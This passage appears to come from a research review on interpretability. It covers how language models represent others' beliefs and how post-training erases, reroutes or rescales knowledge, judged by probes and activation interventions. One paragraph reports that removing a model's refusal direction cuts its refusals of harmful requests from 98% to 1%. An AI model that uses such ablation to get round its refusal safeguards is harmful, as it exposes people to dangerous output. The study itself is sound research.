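One study seems to point the other way. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, found that changing about 0.001% of a model's weights can sharply reduce its theory-of-mind scores. They estimated how much each weight affected the model's error on false-belief stories, and removed from the list the weights that mattered most for ordinary text. They then set the remaining sensitive weights to an average value. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing at most about 32,000 of 8 billion weights lowered the average score from 61% to 51%. In Qwen2.5-7B the score fell from 67% to 43%. Random sets of weights had no such effect. (The researchers tried about 25 sizes of set for each model and reported the most damaging one, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is.)

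The sensitive weights help track where words are in a text. Most of the models used rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of each token's activation by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that attention heads can take the distance between two tokens into account. The weights with the largest changes were in the parts of the attention heads that use these rotations. Attention heads normally place spare attention on the first token of a text, but changing these weights also redirected that attention to the wrong words.

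As expected, the damage affected far more than the models' handling of beliefs. The models became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most lost accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Jamba, which doesn't use rotary position embedding, scored 62% on the false-belief tests before the change and 63% after it. The researchers found no set of weights that, when changed, significantly reduced Jamba's theory-of-mind score.

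The study is therefore compatible with a distributed account. Weights are the fixed numbers a model uses to process every text, while activations are the values it computes for a particular text. The same few weights act on every token, so damaging them can distort thousands of activations at once. The model needs these weights to track Maxi's belief, but it doesn't store the belief in them.

The damage didn't always affect false beliefs either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 88% to 96% on stories about a mislabelled container whose contents the character doesn't know. When the character did know the contents, the model's score fell from 90% to 67%. The model had become worse at telling an informed character from an uninformed one, which the false-belief score alone would not have shown.

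### Across heads

Sahin and colleagues found the two groups of heads described earlier by testing each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately, using pairs of stories. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice would still look for it on Elm Avenue. In the matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches the owner move it to Elm Avenue, so she would again look for it on Elm Avenue.

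The researchers copied one head's output from the first story into the second. Both stories have the same answer, so a head that carried only the answer would change nothing. A head that carried the information that Alice's belief is out of date should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's original location in the second story. Juniper Lane is wrong in both stories, so this effect is easy to tell apart from copying the answer. In other pairs of stories, the researchers changed the answer but not whether the belief was out of date.

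Forty-nine attention heads reliably affected whether the model treated the belief as out of date, with the strongest effects in layers 29 to 35 of 48. The 34 results for heads that affected the choice of answer were strongest in layers 36 to 46, and only a few heads appeared in both groups. When the researchers changed both properties together, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when they changed each property separately, with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma-2-27B also relied on mostly different heads for the two properties.

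The researchers measured these effects in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Raising one answer's logit by 1 relative to another multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Copying a single head's output shifted the balance between the two locations by at most 5.4 logits on average, while steering 22 of the heads together shifted it by 20.9. The comparison is rough because the interventions differ, but another test shows that the heads act jointly. When the researchers shuffled the same 22 directions among the heads, the effect almost disappeared, which shows that each head contributes its own part of the pattern.

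This only partly fits the definition of a distributed pattern. No single head can produce the full effect, but Zhu and colleagues could use probes to read a character's belief quite well from individual heads. The information seems to exist in several copies, while its influence on the answer depends on many heads together.

When a story has several characters, the model needs more than a signal that someone's belief is out of date. It also needs to know whose belief it is and what that person last saw. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism for this, which Sahin and colleagues describe in terms of addresses and pointers. In this account, the model stores an identifier next to a piece of information and puts a copy at the later token where it will need that information. Attention heads then match the two copies and fetch the information. Sahin and colleagues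 suggest that this mechanism works together with the out-of-date signal. The signal would select the old or the new location, and the matching identifiers would lead to the word itself. This remains a conjecture because they tested only stories with one relevant belief. It would be worth testing with several characters, since Rivière and colleagues found that Olmo 2 13B doesn't keep two characters' beliefs fully separate.

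### Across layers

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* found that the state of the world was generally readable from the first layers, while the character's view became readable only in the middle layers. This order makes sense if the model has to combine what happened with what the character saw. This finding and the two groups of heads in Qwen suggest that successive layers have different functions.

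Li, Shi and Deng (2026) concluded instead, in *CoSToM*, that models encode mental states mainly in the early layers. They had one copy of a model read dialogues in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. They then transplanted its activations from a chosen layer into a second copy, which answered questions about what the negotiators believed, wanted and intended. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy identified the first negotiator's desires 41% of the time with activations from layer 2, compared with 2% with activations from layer 24.

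But the second copy is a complete language model and can make inferences itself. If early activations still contain most of the wording of the dialogue, the second copy can work out the answer from them much as it would from the text. Its score with layer 2 was close to the baseline of 40%. Later activations may fail because they have a form that the second copy can't use, or because the first copy is already computing its next word. Li and colleagues also found that ordinary probes worked best in early layers, which is harder to explain this way. However, negotiators often say what they want, so a probe may not need any inference about their minds, whereas in Maxi's case nobody states the belief.

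Li and colleagues then trained small additions to the early layers so that the second copy answered correctly. The score for desires at layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%. When the improved activations guided replies in the negotiation, human judges' rating of the replies' social reasoning rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that early layers are a good place to intervene. We would expect that wherever the inference takes place, because every later layer builds on them.

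Their paper also gives an example of knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. When asked directly, a model correctly inferred that its negotiating partner wanted firewood. But when instructed only to continue the negotiation, it offered water. It made a suitable offer when instructed to consider mental states.

The later stages also involve more than one path. Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in the residual stream after layer 41 between false-belief and true-belief stories, then subtracted it in the false-belief stories. The later heads then attended more to the truck's new location than to the old one. The subtraction shifted the logit difference between the two answers by 13.5, but the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. Undoing the change in 26 of the later heads reversed only 21% of the shift. In true-belief stories, where the researchers had added the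 difference instead, it reversed 58%. Much of the signal must therefore reach the answer by routes other than these heads.

### Shared with tasks that involve no minds

As controls, Sahin and colleagues used the outdated photographs mentioned earlier and short computer programs that pose the same problem. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, and the copy keeps its old contents when `a` changes. The line `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`.

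Most of the attention heads that registered an outdated belief also registered an outdated photograph or an independent copy of a list. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code. Directions taken from the other tasks could also steer answers about beliefs. The photograph direction had 111% of the effect of the belief direction, and the code direction had 75%. Transfer from beliefs to the other tasks was weaker. On code, the belief direction had only 36% of the effect of code's own direction, so the tasks don't share all of their processing.

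In people, by contrast, a region near the back of the brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no comparable mechanism specific to beliefs in the models, but they didn't rule one out. They used only three story templates, and none of their stories involved nested beliefs, desires or intentions.

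Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for overlap between theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. Setting the selective units to zero also lowered pragmatics scores, again slightly more than the control did. It didn't reliably lower scores on tests of grammar or logical relations between sentences. But the researchers couldn't show that pragmatics scores fell more than scores on these basic language tests, so the evidence for a specifically social set of shared units is weak.

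The same units also affected entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are as they move in a text, which Maxi's story also requires. The shared part may therefore have less to do with minds than with tracking changing situations, which agrees with the results for photographs and code.

The way Tsvilodub and colleagues found their units complicates comparison between the two studies. One of the main contrasts they used was between false beliefs and outdated photographs or schedules. This contrast cancels out any mechanism that responds equally to both, which is the kind Sahin and colleagues found. That may be one reason why the selective units mattered only a little more than the control units.

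The evidence that beliefs, photographs and code share a mechanism makes it less likely that preference training erases that mechanism, because human raters have no obvious reason to penalise a model for correctly saying that a photograph is out of date or that a copied list keeps its contents. If preference training did destroy the mechanism, the model should get worse at photographs and code as well as at beliefs. If it got worse only at beliefs, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, for example in how the model links a belief to a particular person or chooses its answer. Sahin and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so their results don't show whether the base models already had the mechanism or whether post-training strengthened it.

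## What can training do to knowledge it no longer rewards?

A rater can like two answers equally even when the answers assume different things about a person. For example, a model might say that an employee reported his colleagues out of duty or out of concern for their customers, and the rater may be happy with either explanation. The model has to use what it has inferred about the employee to choose between them. But if both earn the same reward, preference training neither directly rewards that inference nor penalizes it.

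In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that can happen to this kind of information. Researchers often lump all three together as "compression".

### Three measures and three fates

Li and colleagues train a linear probe to recover a piece of information from a model's activations, which tests whether the model still represents it. They also change that information alone and see whether the model's decision changes, which tests whether the decision still uses it. Finally, they calculate what share of the activations' variance across texts comes from that information. They compare all three results with those for the base model to see what training did to the information.

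| Fate | Still represented? | Still used in the decision? | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No | No | Falls |
| Rerouted | Yes | Much less, or not at all | Can change either way |
| Rescaled | Yes | Yes | Falls |

The hypothesis about social knowledge predicts rerouting whenever post-training makes a model stop expressing something it can still infer, because rescaling alone would not change the model's answers.

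### Why a shrinking spectrum does not show loss

Many studies of post-training look at the spectrum of a model's activations, which is the amount of variance along each of their main directions. After post-training, fewer directions often account for most of the variance. This can happen without the model losing information.

In the first section's made-up example, the direction for spite gave a score of 15 for the spiteful sentence and 6 for the dutiful one. If training shrinks this part of the activation to a tenth of its size, the scores become 1.5 and 0.6, and the variance along the direction falls to a hundredth of what it was. But if the next layer multiplies the same part by ten, everything after it is the same as before. A probe can also still separate the sentences by using larger weights.

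Li and colleagues prove this in general. Any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations can be undone at the next layer, so the same function is compatible with very different spectra. They also did it to a trained model, scaling down the part of the activations that carried the ignored information and compensating afterwards. The information's share of the variance fell by a factor of 20 to 100, while the probe results and the effect on decisions stayed the same to numerical precision. Ordinary post-training had similar results: in 153 of the 172 runs where the share fell below a tenth of its original value, probes still recovered the information at least 90% as well as before. (A probe that penalises large weights can mistake this shrinkage for loss, and the same caution applies to the partisan direction that post-training compresses in Llama 3.1.)

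Shrinkage slows later training. A new linear readout, trained on the frozen base model to use the ignored information, needed 154 to 244 steps to get 95% of the attainable reward. On the frozen model after supervised fine-tuning, a new readout had not reached that level in 2,000 steps. Information can remain in a model and still be hard for later training to use. In one case, a probe could still explain 93% of the variation in the information, yet the new readout learned no faster than it would have on an untrained network.

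### What the KL anchor preserves

The formula for the ideal model under RLHF, given in the first section without a derivation, says a good deal about which information the model must go on using. For a single prompt, let *pᵢ* be the reference model's probability of answer *i*, *rᵢ* the reward for that answer, and *qᵢ* its probability after training. RLHF then maximises

$$\sum_i q_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

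with the condition that the probabilities *qᵢ* add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. We add a term λ(Σ*qᵢ* − 1) to enforce the condition and set the derivative with respect to each *qᵢ* to zero:

$$r_i - \beta\left(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to log *qᵢ* = log *pᵢ* + *rᵢ*/β + a constant. Taking exponentials gives

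$$q_i \;\propto\; p_i\, e^{\,r_i/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives three explanations of the employee's report, raters like two of them equally, and β is 0.5. The two they like have a reward of 1, which gives a factor of e² ≈ 7.39, and the third has a reward of 0, which gives a factor of 1.

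| Explanation | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × factor | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.6 | 1 | 4.43 | 0.73 |
| Concern for customers | 0.2 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| Spite | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Spite nearly disappears, but duty is still three times as likely as concern. That ratio stays the same for any β above zero, because answers with equal rewards have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor.

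In a second hypothetical story, the employee has just met a customer who lost her savings, and the reference model gives duty 0.2 and concern 0.6. The rewards are unchanged, so the ideal model gives duty 0.24 and concern 0.73. To respond differently to the two stories, it must still distinguish them. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that if the reference model's choice among equally rewarded answers depends on some information, the ideal anchored model must represent and use that information.

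By the same formula, a smaller β widens the gap between rewarded and unrewarded answers but leaves the 3 to 1 preference unchanged, so the ignored information accounts for a smaller share of the variance in the outputs. In the researchers' main experiment, the theory predicts that this share falls from 30% in the reference model to 0.3% at β = 0.04, while the information's effect on the choice between equally rewarded answers stays the same.

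A model may also need information that doesn't directly affect its reward to work out something that does. Suppose there are two hidden switches, the reward depends only on the first, and a clue reveals only whether the two match. The model can use the clue to work out the first switch's position only if it remembers the second's. Similarly, whether Anna saw her keys being moved may be irrelevant to one answer but determine the next. A transformer is under less pressure to remember such information than a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from token to token, because a transformer can look back at the text and work the information out again.

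### Demonstrations and reward without an anchor

Supervised fine-tuning lacks this protection, because the person who wrote the training answers has already chosen among the good ones. If the writer always explains a report by duty, the ideal model does too in both stories, so it no longer needs to know which story it is reading to give this answer. Li and colleagues assume that the writer's choice among good answers doesn't depend on the information the reward ignores. But human writers pay attention to characters' motives and beliefs, so real demonstrations probably preserve more social knowledge than this assumption implies.

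Reinforcement learning without an anchor doesn't determine how often a model gives each of several equally rewarded answers. In the example, a model earns the full reward whether it always says duty, always says concern, or keeps the 3 to 1 ratio. Models often drift towards a few outputs anyway. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this drift to the objective of maximising expected reward, and a KL anchor opposes the drift without removing that cause.

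How much this matters for preference training depends on how common the anchor is. Li and colleagues write that most current recipes leave it out, while the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that most papers include it. The two sources may be counting different methods, since the recipes Li and colleagues cite reward verifiably correct answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Standard RLHF has the anchor, and DPO inherits it through β.

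### Tests in small artificial worlds

To measure all three fates, the researchers needed to know in advance exactly which information the reward ignores. They built worlds based on hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits tokens that give clues about it. In the main world, the state has two independent parts, called the task and the nuisance. There are six tokens, two for each of three task values. A model must track both parts to predict the next token well.

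At certain points a marker prompts the model to choose a token, and either of the two tokens that belong to the current task value earns a reward. The nuisance therefore plays the same role as the employee's exact motive in the earlier example. To test whether the model uses the nuisance, the researchers compared pairs of sequences with identical clues about the task but different clues about the nuisance.

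Some information about the nuisance is visible, meaning that it affects the prediction of the next token. The rest is invisible and affects only predictions further ahead. For example, one of the three nuisance states emits either of two symbols with equal probability. Being certain of that state gives the same next-token prediction as assigning equal probability to the other two states, but the predictions for later tokens differ.

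Li and colleagues pretrained small four-layer transformers until their predictions were nearly optimal, then post-trained them in different ways for 5,000 steps. The table gives each result as a fraction of the base model's value. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards.

| Training | Visible part decodable | Invisible part decodable | Use in decision | Share of variance | Fate |
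|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Mildly rescaled |
| Anchored reinforcement learning (β = 0.04) and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 | Rescaled |
| Reinforcement learning without an anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 | Rerouted |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 | Rerouted |
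| Supervised fine-tuning, 50,000 steps with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 | Invisible part erased |
| Anchored (β = 0.04), 50,000 steps with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 | Rescaled |

In one supervised model, probes recovered the visible information 98% as well as before, but its effect on the decision fell to 15% of the original level. The information still affected the model's ordinary next-token predictions, at 56% of the original level.

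That model earned an average reward of 0.693, and a model trained with an anchor at β = 1 earned 0.691, so a test that only counted rewarded answers couldn't have distinguished them. But the anchored model used the information just as much as the base model did.

Erasing the information took much more pressure. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights a little at every step, so any information the training objective doesn't maintain gradually fades. Under strong weight decay, supervised fine-tuning left 69% of the invisible information decodable after 10,000 steps, 30% after 30,000 and 0.1% after 50,000. Probes could still recover 90% of the visible information at that point. These long runs used only one random seed, but the difference looks far too large to be noise.

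Training sometimes changed how the surviving information was represented. In anchored runs at β = 0.04, the pattern that carried it rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. Probes trained on the base model then failed, but new probes trained on the post-trained model found the information intact. The failure of a base-model probe is therefore weak evidence that training erased the information.

### Checks in pretrained language models

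These transformers are tiny and were not trained on text about people, so Li and colleagues also compared three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each model read a stream of 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov process it had never seen and had to infer the hidden state. Probes recovered the model's estimate of this state almost equally well before and after post-training, with the best score changing by at most 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The invisible part also remained readable, apart from three larger changes in the smallest model. Meanwhile, the effective number of directions carrying the variance in the later layers fell by 12 to 19%, so an analysis of the spectrum alone would have suggested that information had been lost.

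The researchers then trained two of the base models, rewarding them for choosing a letter from the right group. Without an anchor, the models' preferences within each group became ten to twenty times stronger on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase would turn a 3 to 1 preference into about 59,000 to 1. With β at 0.3 or above, preferences overshot at first but returned to roughly the original ratio within 1,000 steps. With β at 0.04, the return took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps in the one run the researchers continued.

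Without an anchor, the small transformers settled on one token in each group whatever the nuisance was, while the Qwen models used the information more strongly than before. So removing the anchor doesn't always cause rerouting, and Li and colleagues leave open why pretrained language models respond differently. Such amplification would make a model overconfident, which could account for some of the lower likelihoods that Binz and colleagues found in post-trained models.

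Li and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, but developers of real assistants usually start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The anchor then preserves the distinctions that the fine-tuned model makes. If fine-tuning has already changed how the model uses some of the base model's social knowledge, the anchor does nothing to restore the original use.

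Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tested this order of training on Llama 3.1 8B with two behaviours, repeating text and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes). For each behaviour, they picked out a small set of units in the feed-forward blocks, found the main directions in which those units' activity varied, and compared these directions before and after training. Overlap ranges from 0, when the directions span perpendicular spaces, to 1, when they span the same space. DPO applied to the base model left an average overlap of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for supervised fine-tuning. DPO applied after fine-tuning did not restore the base model's directions.

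Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a model's internal geometry, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses it. But DPO may have changed the geometry less because it changed the behaviour less. On their two measures of sycophancy, the model that DPO trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.37 and 0.47, and the one it trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.34 and 0.44. The difference was much larger with supervised fine-tuning, where the more sycophantic model scored 0.89 and 0.65 and the less sycophantic one scored 0.44 and 0.33. This comparison does not affect the finding that later DPO does not undo the effects of fine-tuning.

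### When raters penalise what the model knows

The framework covers information that makes no difference to the reward. Preference training may instead penalize the use of social knowledge, since raters can mark down an answer that voices a stereotype or accuses someone of spite. This is the main gap between the theory and the hypothesis about social knowledge.

Suppose raters dislike any mention of spite equally in every story, and the reference model mentions it 20% of the time in one story and 2% of the time in another. With the rewards and β from the earlier example, the formula for the anchored optimum lowers these figures to about 3.3% and 0.3%. The odds of mentioning spite remain about 12 times higher in the first story, so in principle the ideal model must still distinguish between the stories.

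But a harsher penalty weakens the incentive to keep this knowledge. If the gap in reward is 5 instead of 1, the model mentions spite about once in 88,000 answers to the first story and once in a million answers to the second, so forgetting the difference between the stories would barely lower its score on the objective. The objective never requires erasure, but when the incentive is too weak to matter, the knowledge survives only if something else the model does depends on it.

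Raters might instead object to an accusation of spite only when the story doesn't support it. The model then has to recognise spite to earn the reward, so training should preserve or even strengthen that knowledge. The effect of penalties on social knowledge therefore depends on whether raters object to such statements in general or only when they are wrong.

Toxic language is the best-studied example of content that training penalises. Lee and colleagues found that DPO bypasses toxic units in GPT-2, which fits rerouting. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found that these units explain only a small part of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and three newer models, but that DPO hardly changed the weights. In all four models, the vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream were nearly the same before and after DPO, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Between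 52% and 58% of neurons shifted away from toxicity and the rest towards it, so toxicity fell overall. However, an unchanged vector in the weights shows only that the model could still produce toxic words, not that its activations still register toxicity in a given text.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found a possible exception in a model's activations. They used DPO to make Gemma-3-1B, a small base model from Google, prefer responses that a classifier rated as less toxic. The proportion of toxic responses fell from 23% to 11%. They then trained new probes to tell the model's toxic responses from its harmless ones. These probes ranked a toxic response above a harmless one only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used probes instead of the classifier to choose the preferred responses, the figure was 93% or higher.

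Another of their results suggests that this may not be the partial erasure it looks like. Probes trained before DPO, and not used in it, still ranked the responses correctly 87% of the time afterwards. A new probe could in principle have learned the same weights as an old one, so it probably scored lower because there were too few toxic responses left to learn from. Wehner and Fritz also warn that their results are noisy and come from a single random seed. At most, the study shows that penalised content can become harder for probes to read.

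### What released models show

Comparisons of released base and post-trained models study realistic training, but nobody knows exactly which information that training rewarded. So these comparisons can show that something stayed the same, but not why.

Du and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that post-trained models inherit how they handle truth from the base model. Their maps of where Llama 3.1 8B processes facts barely changed with post-training. They also trained probes for truth on the base model and applied them to the post-trained model without adjustment. On six sets of statements, these probes were at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than probes trained on the post-trained model, and on three sets they were more accurate. Adding the base model's truth direction to the post-trained model's activations also switched its answers between true and false about as effectively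 as adding the post-trained model's own truth direction. So both the representation of truth and its use seem to come from pretraining.

The maps of factual knowledge are slightly weaker evidence than their correlations of 0.98 or higher suggest. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small differences. On some sets of statements, the value at a single position still changed by half the full scale.

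Refusal behaved differently. The post-trained model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction only reduced it to 95%. Post-training had evidently built or rebuilt the pattern that controls refusal. Moreover, developers want a model to use what it knows about truth, so the survival of that knowledge doesn't show what happens to knowledge that raters ignore or dislike.

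*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compares weights directly before and after post-training. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a number for how strongly the matrix stretches input along that direction. Post-training multiplied nearly all of these numbers by about the same amount and rotated the input and output directions together.

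They tested whether these regularities matter by editing the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics. Replacing the post-trained model's stretch factors with suitably scaled ones from its base model left its score on a set of school mathematics problems at about 85%. Using factors from a different base model reduced the score to zero. Undoing the rotation on one side only also reduced it to zero, and applying the matching rotation again brought it back to 85%.

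He and Cao say this explains why post-training depends on what a model learned in pretraining, since post-training only turns and scales a structure that already exists. But we would expect any small change to a matrix to produce a shared rotation. When two stretch factors are nearly equal, a slight change to the weights can turn the corresponding directions a long way, and the input and output sides have to turn together or the matrix as a whole would change much more. The study therefore supports the view that post-trained weights stay close to the base model's. It doesn't show that any particular knowledge survives, and the toxicity experiments show that tiny changes to the weights can alter behaviour considerably.

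Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, compared base and post-trained models to see which directions the weight changes follow. They separated the query and key matrices, which attention heads use to read the residual stream and determine where to attend, from the matrices that write results back into it. Across 14 comparisons, changes to the query and key matrices fell along the main directions of the incoming activations 2.08 times as much as chance would predict, while changes to the writing matrices fell along the directions that most affect the next token only 1.10 times as much as chance.

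Ruscio and Thompson found the same pattern in the last stretch of pretraining of Pythia-410M, a small research model, where the figure for the reading matrices was 3.30. When they continued training this model with ordinary text prediction, supervised fine-tuning or DPO, all three produced the pattern. It therefore appears in late training of any kind, including further pretraining, which can teach a model new facts. This means we can't use the pattern to determine whether post-training changes a model's stored knowledge or only what the model pays attention to when using it.

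Another of their experiments gives more support to inheritance. They took directions from the final matrix, which converts the residual stream into scores for each possible word, and partly removed them from the writing matrices. This made the target words, such as the names of capitals, continents and chemical elements, 20 to 31 times less likely in the two base models and 7 to 17 times less likely in six of eight post-trained models. The routes by which a model turns its activations into words therefore seem to survive post-training in most cases, though the change had almost no effect on one model, OLMo-2-7B.

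## How can a probe tell suppression from absence?

Comparing whole models shows how much post-training changed them, but researchers have to look for a specific piece of social knowledge to find out whether it survived. Suppose they test whether a model recognises envy, using a story in which Tom gets a promotion and Priya leaves his party early. In one version, Priya had applied for the job and her colleague Lena hadn't. In the other, Lena had applied and Priya hadn't. When asked why Priya left, the base model sometimes mentions envy in the first version, but the post-trained model nearly always says she was tired. The post-trained model may no longer infer the envy, or it may infer it and leave it out.

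### The procedure

A test that can separate these two possibilities has six steps.

1. Choose a property, such as whether the main character is envious, and write many pairs of stories that differ in that property and in as little else as possible.
2. Record the model's activations as it reads the stories, and train a probe on some of them to predict the labels.
3. Check the probe on kinds of story that were not in its training set, and on control labels that have nothing to do with envy.
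4. Do this for both the base model and the post-trained model.
5. Compare the probe's reading of each story with the model's answer.
6. Change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

The probe in step 2 is usually linear. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write such a probe as *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the activation and training chooses the numbers in *W* and *b*. With only two labels, *W* is a single direction *w*, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

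$$P(\text{envy} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With the first section's direction (2, 1, 2), the spiteful sentence scored 15 and the dutiful one 6. If *b* is −10.5, the totals are 4.5 and −4.5, so the probe gives a 99% probability of spite for the spiteful sentence and 1% for the dutiful one.

### Why a probe can succeed when the knowledge is missing

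A flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting information the model has already computed. For example, it could memorise which names tend to appear in stories about envy. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

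For the envy stories, researchers could give each character's name a random label. If a linear probe scores 88% on envy and 54% on the random labels, its selectivity is the difference, 34 points. A small neural network used as a probe might score 91% and 85%, a selectivity of only 6 points, so its higher accuracy on envy would be weaker evidence about the model. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how simple a probe should be, and so reports results for both kinds.

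A probe can also rely on wording. If "applied" appeared only in the envy stories, the probe could just detect that word. The two versions of Priya's story use the same words, so a probe has to distinguish them by who applied. Linear probes can detect this kind of information. Zhang and McCoy trained them to identify the subject, verb and object of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" from the activation at the full stop, and the probes were highly accurate in all three language models tested.

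But such a probe might still detect only that Priya lost out. So it should also detect envy with a different cause, such as a friend's new house, and give a low score when someone fails to get a job and is relieved.

Even a sound probe shows only that the information is there. After Li and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to a small recurrent network, probes could still recover about half of one kind of information, but that information's effect on the network's later predictions had fallen to 1% of its original level. Someone measuring only probe accuracy would have missed most of that change.

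### Why a probe can fail when the knowledge is there

A probe can miss information that a model represents if researchers test it on the wrong tokens. Dimofte and colleagues studied two models that navigated mazes, writing out their reasoning before each move. They cut the reasoning off at a chosen token, made the model pick a direction immediately, and trained probes to predict that choice from the activation at the token. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, linear probes reached 35% on randomly chosen tokens but 50% on tokens where the model seemed closest to naming a direction. The researchers found these tokens with the J-lens, explained below. Probes still did better at such tokens after the researchers excluded every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it, so the probes weren't just detecting those words. A study limited to random tokens could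 have concluded that the model represented very little about its next move.

The information may also be in a form that a linear probe can't detect. On the better tokens, small neural networks reached 62%, compared with 50% for linear probes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their linear probes would count information as lost if it survived only in a nonlinear form. Before calling something absent, researchers should try a more flexible probe and use control labels to check that the probe isn't learning the task on its own. They should also use the same stories to train a probe for something the model must represent, such as who got the promotion. If that probe fails too, there may be too few stories to train on.

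Post-training can also change a direction without losing any information. Suppose it reverses the sign of the second and third numbers in every activation. The spiteful sentence changes from (4, 1, 3) to (4, −1, −3), and the dutiful one from (4, −2, 0) to (4, 2, 0). The base model's probe now scores them 1 and 10, reversing their order. But a new probe with weights (2, −1, −2) gives the original scores of 15 and 6. Li and colleagues' proof about invertible linear transformations also covers new probes, provided that their training doesn't penalise large weights.

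This is why researchers need to train a new probe for each model before concluding that post-training erased something. The old probe is still worth trying, because if it works, the information has survived in the same form. For example, Du and colleagues' base-model probes for truth also worked on the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

Penalties on large weights cause a separate problem. Ridge regression, a common way to train probes, chooses the weights that minimise

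$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where *yᵢ* is the value to predict from activation *hᵢ*. The second term discourages large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting. Ordinary least squares leaves it out. Li and colleagues took activations that contained a known piece of information, shrank the part that carried it to 3% of its size, and adjusted the readout to compensate. A probe then needs weights about 33 times as large to recover the information, which makes the penalty on them about 1,100 times as large. With least squares, the probe's R², the share of the variation it explains, stayed at 0.954. With ridge regression it fell to 0.139, although no information had been lost.

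Li and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance, and by fitting the probe without a penalty. This requires a lot of data. A probe with 4,096 weights and no penalty can fit almost any labels on a few hundred stories, so only its accuracy on unseen stories is informative.

### Can the model report what a probe can read?

When a probe detects envy that the answer doesn't mention, the model may be suppressing it, or may represent it in a form that it can't put into words at that moment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference in Anthropic's models. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

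To build the lens, they calculated how a tiny change to the activation at a given layer would change the last layer's activation, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. The lens then treats an activation *h* as though it had reached the end of the model:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J h)\big).$$

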